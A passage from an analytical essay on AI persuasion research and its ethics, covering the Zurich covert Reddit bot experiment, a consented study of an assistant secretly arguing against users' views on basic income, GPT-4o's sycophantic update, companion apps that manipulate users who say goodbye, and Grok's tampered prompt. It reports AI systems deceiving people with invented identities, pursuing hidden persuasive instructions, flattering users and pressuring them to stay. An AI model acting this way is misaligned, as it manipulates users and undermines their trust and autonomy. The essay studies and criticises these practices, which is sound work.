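A delta also shows only that someone publicly credited a reply. Some users may have been bots, and others may have awarded a delta out of courtesy. Nobody asked users a month later what they believed, and the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up in 2026 had lost most of their effect within ten months. People also come to r/ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, which may make them easier to persuade than most people.

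Reports of the experiment give several different totals:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,783 comments | The total reported by The Decoder, which won 137 deltas |
| 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions | The archive that Reddit allowed the moderators to release |
| 1,061 posts | The posts that received AI comments, according to the researchers' abstract |
| 478 posts | The posts left after the researchers dropped deleted ones |

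The abstract covers fewer posts than the archive partly because the researchers wrote it while the experiment was still running. The archive also includes comments from five subreddits (Reddit's forums), not just r/ChangeMyView. No one has published an explanation for the gap of 251 comments between the first two totals. The archive may be missing comments that Reddit or the researchers had already deleted.

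The AI comments' success rate depends on which total is used. If 1,783 comments won 137 deltas, the rate was 7.7%, compared with roughly 15% across the three AI conditions in the abstract. The lower rate is still almost three times the human rate, but the two are not directly comparable because some of the AI comments may have been follow-up replies. It is reasonable to conclude that the AI comments won deltas more often than typical human comments did, but the claim that AI is six times as persuasive as people needs much better evidence.

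The archive's median comment was 226 words long, and it contains only slightly more comments than discussions. The typical user therefore received a single message, so even this unusually realistic study provides little evidence about long conversations with a chatbot.

### Whether anyone noticed

The researchers also reported that forum users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. They took this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

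Some users may have had suspicions that they didn't post because of the forum's rules, though. In CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the post that revealed the experiment, the moderators reassured members that discussing the fake accounts would not break Rule 3, which suggests that accusing another commenter of being a bot normally could.

Reddit's own systems detected some of the accounts. When the researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, they listed some accounts that Reddit had already removed for breaking its terms of service. The archive covers 33 accounts, and only 13 were still active when the moderators published their list, so Reddit had probably removed about 20. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said in a statement quoted by Deccan Herald that the company had detected many of the fake accounts.

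Reddit banned some of the accounts before the moderators complained, although Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why it waited for the complaint. It apparently treated those accounts as ordinary rule-breakers and didn't realise that they belonged to one experiment. Platforms can therefore catch some AI accounts without understanding what they are for.

### How the experiment escaped oversight

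The ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told nobody on the forum until they had finished collecting data, and they broke the rule against undisclosed AI.

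They could do this because the committee's advice was not legally binding. The University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the committee's rules of procedure, allows it to give a positive, conditional or negative opinion. Unlike an American ethics board, the committee can't stop a study.

The procedures also let researchers submit a group application for several related studies before they have settled every detail. They "should" apply again if they later make a change that could raise ethical concerns. The moderators say that the researchers had approval for arguments based on values, then switched to personalised arguments and specially trained models without going back to the committee. The committee could hardly have identified the risks of these changes by reviewing the original plan.

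In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. It said that none of its own researchers or students were working on the project at the time, and that the project's researchers were responsible for it. Yet the abstract cites the university's approval, and the researchers gave the moderators an approval number. If the university's account is right, the researchers relied on the approval of an institution that no longer supervised them.

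The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The committee replied that it had no legal power to do so. It had investigated, and the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress.

According to a magazine report in the AI Incident Database, more than a month of discussion followed. On 26 April the moderators told the forum what had happened. Within three days, Lee announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers, and the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologised. The timeline in *How Far Did They Go?* shows that the researchers had finished the experiment before the backlash, although the paper also says that the backlash halted it. The objections stopped publication,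 which protects the people involved much less than stopping the experiment would have.

The university promised an internal investigation. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that reports of profiling concerned her, but she had not opened a formal inquiry and first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. The university, the commissioner and Reddit do not appear to have announced an outcome since.

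The committee also promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Its guidance for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), requires researchers who run covert studies to explain the deception as soon as they finish collecting data, and to get each participant's written consent before using that person's data. Under that rule, the Reddit researchers would have had to contact every user whose posts they wanted to analyse.

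But the guidance doesn't mention online communities or AI. It still allows group applications, which can last up to four years, and leaves researchers to judge whether a change needs a new review. Under the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), the person responsible for a study decides whether to apply to the committee. The committee may now consult communities in practice, but a team that didn't want to ask permission could still use some of the same gaps.

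### The researchers' defence

In their message to the moderators, the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible.

Platforms and governments need to know whether AI accounts can change people's minds on public forums. Most earlier experiments had used volunteers who knew they were in a study, so the moderators slightly overstated their case when they replied that the research demonstrated nothing new.

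A study's importance depends on how much people can learn from it, and this one can't show whether the invented identities helped or whether an AI that told the truth about itself would have done as well. The researchers didn't randomly assign the identities, and the archive doesn't show which condition produced each comment. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". The researchers also gave up much of the benefit that was supposed to justify the deception when they decided not to publish.

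The researchers' best argument about risk was that people on r/ChangeMyView ask others to argue with them. The argument has some merit, because a user who posts an opinion there has invited persuasion, which a retailer's customer has not. But the user agreed to hear arguments from people who follow the forum's rules, not to read false testimony from a machine that has analyzed their posting history.

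The human check didn't prevent much either. According to The Decoder, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, although the researchers maintained that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". A reviewer looking only for abusive language might also have approved a comment falsely presented as a rape survivor's, because its language was polite.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI partly to spare its members from being deceived, and researchers can't treat a risk as ordinary when they had to break the rules to create it, even if people on anonymous forums meet liars every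 day.

The experiment may have done other harm too. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, lists harm to the marginalised groups that the bots impersonated, to the forum itself and to public trust in science. Any rape survivor who confided in the bot posing as a survivor would not have known that it was a bot.

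In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can work without that trust. Such a loss of trust is plausible, but nobody has shown how large it was. Researchers could look for it in public records, for example by checking whether members posted less or awarded fewer deltas after April 2025.

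The argument against disclosure is partly right, because a comment labelled as AI could not have passed as a rape survivor's testimony. But if the aim was to test AI's arguments, a label might have changed little. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label didn't make a political chatbot less persuasive, though nearly all participants realised it was AI even without the label. The forum's rule bans only undisclosed AI, so the researchers could at least have asked the moderators about a labelled test.

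The need for secrecy during an experiment also does not justify silence afterwards. The researchers had the username of everyone they had replied to and could have sent each person an explanation and a chance to withdraw their data. They told the moderators instead, and most users learned about the experiment from a public post or the news. Users who missed both may still believe that the accounts belonged to real people, such as a surrogate mother.

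### OpenAI's test on the same forum

OpenAI has tested persuasion with material from r/ChangeMyView without posting anything there. Its models wrote replies to downloaded posts, and recruited evaluators judged how persuasive the replies were. The moderators cited this test as proof that the Zurich researchers could have designed a more ethical study.

| | Zurich experiment | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
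| Who read the AI replies | Forum users who thought a person had written them | Recruited evaluators |
| What counted as success | A delta from the person who held the opinion | An evaluator's judgement |
| Main risk | Deception, profiling and loss of trust in the forum | Use of people's posts for a purpose they may not have expected |
| Main weakness | Unclear comparison with people and no later follow-up | Evaluators may not hold the opinion under attack |

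The two tests measure different things. An evaluator can say that an argument for paying all teachers equally is well made, but the person who posted the opposite view may have taught physics for years and find it useless. OpenAI's method is good for comparing models and spotting a large jump in ability before release, but it can't show how often people would change their minds.

Researchers could find out how much this matters without deceiving anyone. They could ask evaluators to rate old human replies from the forum without seeing which ones had won deltas. If the highest-rated replies were also the ones that had changed people's minds, ratings of AI replies would be a reasonable substitute for a live test. If not, researchers would at least have a better argument for a more realistic test.

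Using old posts also raises questions about consent. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train models on its content, but that doesn't mean each user consented. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team that retracted a paper after its research distressed the online community it had studied. It also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. These concerns are real, but reading someone's public post is much less serious than lying to them about who is answering it.

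### Who can agree on behalf of a forum

Hurst accepts that a study can sometimes go ahead without individual consent, under conditions similar to those in the Common Rule, as long as participants can withdraw their data afterwards. Even then, she says, researchers working in a community need permission from whoever is responsible for it. She compares the moderators to school administrators, whom researchers would ask before starting a study in classrooms.

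The moderators say they would have refused permission. That may be why the researchers didn't ask, but it doesn't excuse them, since permission means little if researchers seek it only when they expect to get it. But the moderators also told Retraction Watch that they were happy to provide data and help to researchers who approached them beforehand.

However, moderators can't consent for each member. They are volunteers who look after a shared space, and some members might disagree with them about whether an experiment is acceptable. Researchers should therefore get both the moderators' permission and the consent of the people whom the AI will try to persuade.

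A study could meet both requirements. With the moderators' agreement, researchers could invite members to join a three-month experiment in which AI would write some of the replies to their posts. Volunteers would not know which replies these were, and a notice could warn everyone else who read the discussions. Volunteers might become more suspicious than usual, which would make the results somewhat less realistic, but people can take part in a long study without constantly thinking about it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups, one of which used a secretly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks.

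A serious objection to giving communities a veto is that the powerful could use it to avoid scrutiny. A company that treats its users badly would not approve a study designed to expose it. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research points out that after earlier scandals, including Facebook's mood experiment, companies restricted independent researchers, citing fears about unethical research, but continued their own experiments on users.

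For that reason, a company's refusal shouldn't automatically block research into its own conduct. The Zurich researchers, however, were not investigating the moderators or exposing wrongdoing by the forum's members. If they had wanted to test Reddit's defences against bots, they could have asked the moderators for a private forum and filled it with volunteers, without needing to make up an account of rape.

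## Field experiments in which people agreed to take part

The Zurich researchers said disclosing the use of AI would have made their experiment impossible. In the summer of 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla asked people for consent and still tested hidden persuasion in everyday use. They built an AI assistant, paid registered voters to use it for about three months, and told them they might see persuasive information. For eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

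### An assistant with a hidden opinion

The team emailed 4.97 million voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The team's assistant could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations, much like well-known commercial assistants. The team asked participants who already used another chatbot to bring a summary of their preferences from it, so that the new assistant would have this information from the start. For four weeks, participants did small paid tasks such as planning a trip, and their average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

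The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people):** The assistant had a confidential instruction to argue against the user's earlier view on UBI whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- **Ordinary assistant (1,106 people):** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation (632 people):** People used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. Then, in the final survey, a chatbot argued directly against their view.

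The confidential instruction was for the assistant to add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation, and only when someone was already discussing a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. A second AI model checked for remarks that seemed forced, and the software removed any that came in a closing paragraph. The team paid people in all three groups $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

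Openings to bring up UBI were rarer than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden persuasion group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The team then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered at least one mention of UBI.

This table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

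| Shift towards the side the AI argued | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In an imagined vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |

The interval for hidden persuasion touches zero, but the result counts as statistically significant because the team had registered a one-sided test in advance, which checks only for movement towards the side argued. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect. Hidden persuasion may have had a small effect or almost none, but the data rule out an effect close to that of the open conversation.

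### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The 0.034 figure is an average over the whole group, including people who never encountered the argument. The confidential instruction raised the share of people with whom the assistant argued its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. (The 60% figure is higher because it counts any mention of UBI.) If the instruction influenced only the people who had such a conversation, the effect on them was:

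0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. If each person reached had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the whole group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Reaching only some of the group would therefore cut the effect roughly in half, which leaves a further fivefold difference to explain.

The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations with the confidential instruction added, to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The third of people predicted to give the most openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

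The assistant's underlying models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, could persuade people. In a separate experiment before the launch, single conversations about UBI shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. A more likely explanation is that the hidden arguments were too short. The sentences that named UBI had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and they appeared while the user was thinking about something else. This fits a 2025 finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that the most persuasive chatbots were those that filled a conversation with facts.

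Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas someone in the hidden persuasion group might have last read about UBI weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the effect was 0.099, or 0.14 after the same kind of adjustment for exposure. These people chose what to talk about, so the comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that some of the effect had faded.

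The tenfold gap therefore compares a recent effect with one that had had time to fade. The team had planned another survey four weeks later, which could have shown how much of the 0.36 remained, but cancelled it because the effect of hidden persuasion was so small.

Two writers had questioned the laboratory results shortly before the experiment appeared. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argued that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that success in studies has not carried over to the outside world. The UBI experiment supports both writers on hidden persuasion by a general assistant, although lack of attention only partly explains the result. The open conversation had a large effect on people from the same pool of users, so a campaign that can get voters to discuss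 its policy with a chatbot may still have a powerful tool.

### What users noticed

People in the hidden persuasion group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to say their assistant was biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, or a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

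Kalla and colleagues conclude that a company that secretly tries to persuade its users could drive some of them away. The evidence is thin. The differences were barely statistically significant, and the hidden persuasion group trusted the assistant as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers were paying people to have ten conversations a week, which would have kept some unhappy users from leaving. A better test would measure how many people keep using the assistant after the payments stop.

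Noticing persuasion gives people only limited protection from it. Participants rated a persuasion attempt as far more likely in the open chat than in a chat about autumn (by 1.55 standard deviations), yet the open chat still changed many more minds than the hidden arguments did.

### What the participants had agreed to

The consent form described the length of the study, the payments and the "possibility of exposure to persuasive information". The ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt. During the experiment, software immediately alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe conversations so they could step in. This protection matters when people may bring any problem to an assistant.

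The researchers don't say which exemption applied. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions doesn't fit an eight-week study well. Coefficient Giving, a private funder, paid for the study, so the federal rule may not have covered it. The risks of the UBI experiment were low, but an eight-week test of hidden political persuasion is unusual enough to deserve a full review.

Participants can validly agree to a surprise only if they know what kind to expect. Someone who reads that they may see "persuasive information" could easily picture an advertisement or a news article. They might not imagine that the assistant helping them plan their budget has a record of their opinion on a policy and a confidential instruction to change it. They might also hesitate to bring a summary from another chatbot, since the assistant could use it in any conversation, including a persuasive one.

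A fuller consent form could say, "At times, the assistant may have hidden instructions to argue against your views on a public issue. We will tell you the issue when the study ends." People would then know the method but not the topic, so they could decide whether to accept it without knowing when to be on guard. A short reminder halfway through the study would help those who had forgotten what they signed.

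General consent was less adequate for a pilot the team ran in July. The team paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and gave the assistant one of two hidden instructions for each person. One instruction was to give a balanced account of social media's effects on mental health. The other was to argue that the effects were good and not to volunteer any harms, unless the user showed signs of distress.

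The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect had fallen to 0.10. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the overall effect was 0.03 and no longer detectable. One belief was slower to recover, and for about eight weeks people who had used the one-sided version were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health.

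The subject matters more here than the size of the effect, because people may rely on that belief when deciding how much time they or their children spend on social media.

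## What released systems have shown that tests missed

Kalla and colleagues decided in advance which opinion their assistant would try to change. By contrast, a company that updates a popular chatbot can unintentionally change how the chatbot influences people, and may have no test that would detect the change. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, even though most of the company's checks had looked good.

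### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Researchers call a chatbot's excessive praise or agreement sycophancy. It can influence people without any hidden goal, because it makes them surer of what they already think. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

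OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores reflect several things, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

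The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. It did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions and no live users. Next, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who got the update liked it.

OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model before launch. Some disliked the change in tone, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company trusted its good test results over the unease of a few experts and released the model. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, calls this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

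OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had shown that the model was too flattering. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

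OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to announce small updates and planned to let volunteers try some models first. The volunteer phase is the most useful change ethically, because it would turn part of a covert test into one that people had agreed to join.

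People noticed the flattery quickly after release, but it was blatant. If the update had made ChatGPT only slightly more agreeable, users might have continued to like it and OpenAI might have kept it.

### Why user approval is a poor safety measure

A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading a reply, but the harm from bad advice may come later or fall on someone else. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people imagined themselves in a conflict with another person and read either a flattering or a more critical reply from an AI. The flattering reply raised people's average rating of how right they had been by 2.1 points, from a baseline of about 3.5, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.3 points, from about 5.1. Yet people who read the flattering reply rated it 0.6 points higher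 for quality, trusted the AI more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

A company that tracked only ratings and return visits would therefore have preferred the version that made people less willing to apologise. The other person in the conflict has no way to rate the chatbot's response. The conflicts were imaginary, so the experiment can't show how many friendships a flattering chatbot damages, but it does show that approval and harm can rise together.

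After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch advice that users come to regret, but it won't catch advice whose effects they never discover, such as a flattering account of a quarrel that permanently convinces someone that a friend was to blame.

User feedback may not be the main source of flattery, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured flattery at each stage of training in three small open models. Developers usually train a model first to imitate example answers and then to produce answers people prefer. After the imitation stage, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

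*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also finds that the usual explanation is too simple. In three sets of ratings, the answers people preferred were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

These results weaken the excuse that chatbots flatter people simply because people ask for it. Developers choose the example answers, so a company that stopped using thumbs-up data could still release a flattering chatbot. The results don't contradict OpenAI's account, which concerns a different model and a new score that upset the balance of an existing system.

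### Flattery in the apps people actually use

More recent models still flatter people, and the way researchers test them may hide some of it. Most researchers send their questions through developer access, a plain connection for programmers, while the public uses apps in which the company adds its own instructions and features. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same prompts both ways, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute.

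They looked for four kinds of flattery: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting a self-serving account of events and siding with whoever tells the story. To measure the last kind, they gave each model the same dispute from both points of view and checked whether it cleared both narrators of blame. This table combines all four measures:

| Model | Flattering through developer access | Flattering in the public app |
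|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek was the exception mainly because its app took sides more consistently. The app cleared both narrators in 43.0% of disputes, compared with 82.3% through developer access. Klem and Peters can't tell which features of the apps caused the differences. Some of what they counted as flattery may be ordinary tact, such as softening criticism.

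A company or outside researcher who tests only the developer version may be measuring behavior the public never sees. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of flattery, 96% of which relied mainly on developer access. According to *SyPS* (2026), tests that use one neutral prompt may also underestimate flattery, because real users often sound confident or upset, or make it clear that they want reassurance.

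### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many earn money from subscriptions and advertising, so their owners benefit when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what happens when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times in each of six apps.

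Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to a goodbye were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. In about 13%, the companion wrote as though it could physically stop the user or refuse them permission to go.

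Auditing an app this way is unusually safe because it tests the real product without exposing any person to manipulation. But it can't show how often real users receive these replies. Only about 12% to 23% of real conversations with three chatbots included a goodbye, although people who had sent more messages were more likely to say one. The audit also covered only new conversations, and a companion app might behave differently with someone who had used it for a year.

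To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app |
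|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm in the story | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint led people to send about 16 times as many messages as the neutral reply did (the paper's headline figure is 14 times). This ratio makes the effect seem larger than it was, because the neutral reply usually ended the conversation and even the hint kept people for less than two minutes on average. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra messaging, but enjoyment did not. Among people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if they might hurt the chatbot's feelings.

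The hint was the most effective tactic and did the company no detectable harm. People who read it recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but were no more likely to say they would stop using the app. Begging and grabbing annoyed people far more and kept them on the app for less time. A company that responded to customers' complaints would therefore move away from the crudest tactics but keep the most effective one.

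Even approved experiments can upset people in ways that researchers don't foresee. After the first of these studies, a participant posted the chatbot's reply on Reddit. Another participant wrote there that it had reminded them of a former partner who threatened suicide to stop them leaving. Screening for loneliness or depression might not have identified that person as at risk.

Nobody outside the companies knows what caused the manipulative replies. Developers may have instructed the systems to keep people talking, or training that rewarded long conversations may have produced the behaviour. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters, so some replies may reflect a story that another user wrote. The manipulation is a process harm in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause.

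### Product tests as experiments on users

A company that sells AI companions could run the same comparison on its own customers by randomly varying the reply to a goodbye and counting messages. That would be a covert field experiment, even if the company didn't call it one. OpenAI's test of the flattering model was also one if the company chose the users at random, as is usual in A/B tests.

The best-known dispute over such tests concerns an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. It showed some people fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones, and removed posts at random for comparison groups. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, a drop of about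 one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Removing negative posts had the opposite effect.

The largest effect in the Facebook experiment by Kramer and his colleagues was about 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small reliably takes about 39,000 people in each group, which few laboratories could recruit. Kramer and his colleagues argued that the effect still mattered, because across all of Facebook it would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The experiment measured words, though, and someone may write in a more subdued tone to match their friends without feeling any sadder.

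Facebook told nobody about the experiment while it was running. The paper treated users' acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent, but *Forbes* reported that Facebook added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University's ethics board did not review the study because it decided that Hancock, who worked at Cornell, wasn't directly engaged in research on people. Facebook had run the experiment, and he had seen only the results. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. The journal later published a statement of concern that the experiment might not have met the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out, and Facebook set up an internal review process.

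Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, defended this kind of testing in 2015. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, without asking them or knowing how its choices affected their mood. Some people feared that friends' gloomy posts depressed readers, and others that cheerful posts made them envious. A test could show which worry was justified. Meyer argued that critics suffer from an "A/B illusion", in which they treat the existing version as safe and the test as the only risk, although nobody has tested the existing version.

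She and her colleagues later found evidence of this reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by printing a safety checklist either on doctors' badges or on posters. People generally thought it appropriate for the director to introduce either version everywhere. They were more likely to object if the director randomly assigned patients to one version or the other to see which saved more lives.

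Other researchers dispute how general the reaction is. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn asked people about tests run by companies and found that people disliked a test no more than they disliked the worst version in it. When people found both versions acceptable, they also accepted the test, even if it involved deception or lacked consent. On this view, people who object to an experiment usually object to something the company is trying out.

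Meyer's argument applies well to part of the GPT-4o episode. Trying the update on a few users first was better than giving it to everyone at once, and a longer test with better measures might have prevented the release. A rule that made A/B tests harder to run than untested releases would give companies a reason to skip the tests.

Her hospital example leaves out the company's aims and its secrecy, which worry critics most. The hospital director and the patients both want fewer infections, whereas a companion company wants longer conversations, which its users may not want. If the company randomly varied its goodbyes and kept whichever held people longest, it would keep the hint. The test would then make the product more manipulative than if the company had written one polite goodbye and never tested it. Secrecy makes this worse, because users can't object to a measure of success they don't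 know about, and other companies and researchers can't learn from the result.

An A/B test is therefore easiest to defend when the company could honestly release either version and measures something its users care about, as in a comparison of two accurate explanations of a phone plan. A test of the false midnight deadline doesn't meet that standard, because Meyer's defence depends on both options being acceptable. For tests that could affect users' moods or political views, a company should also ask for volunteers and publish the results, including unfavourable ones.

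### Grok and changes made after testing

A company can also change a released chatbot without testing the change. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. The term refers to the false claim that white people there are the victims of an organised campaign of killing. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

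xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives along with each question, at about 3:15 that morning. The new text told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. An xAI employee had made the change, according to the Associated Press (2025). xAI had a review process for such changes, but the company admitted that the employee had got around it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports.

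No test before release could have caught this, because the model xAI had tested was sound enough until someone changed its instructions. The company had blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February, according to The Decoder. This time it promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team, SpaceDaily reported. In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI took it offline for a time, according to PolitiFact.

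Users spotted the May change within hours because it was so clumsy that people who asked about baseball got answers about genocide. Brief, well-timed remarks like those in the eight-week experiment on basic income would have been much harder to notice. Publishing prompts helps because outsiders can compare versions, but it doesn't reveal changes made through training, and readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

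### How often people ask chatbots about elections

Observation can also show how much opportunity a chatbot has to influence people. Laboratory studies of political persuasion start a political conversation with every participant, but most people who open a chatbot want something else. For Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, the company analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from a single week. In the United States:

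- 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues.
- 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting.
- About 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.
- About 0.002% broke the company's rules on elections.

The last two figures are based on very few cases. Even if all 250,000 conversations had been with American users, users would have asked how to vote in only about 25 of them.

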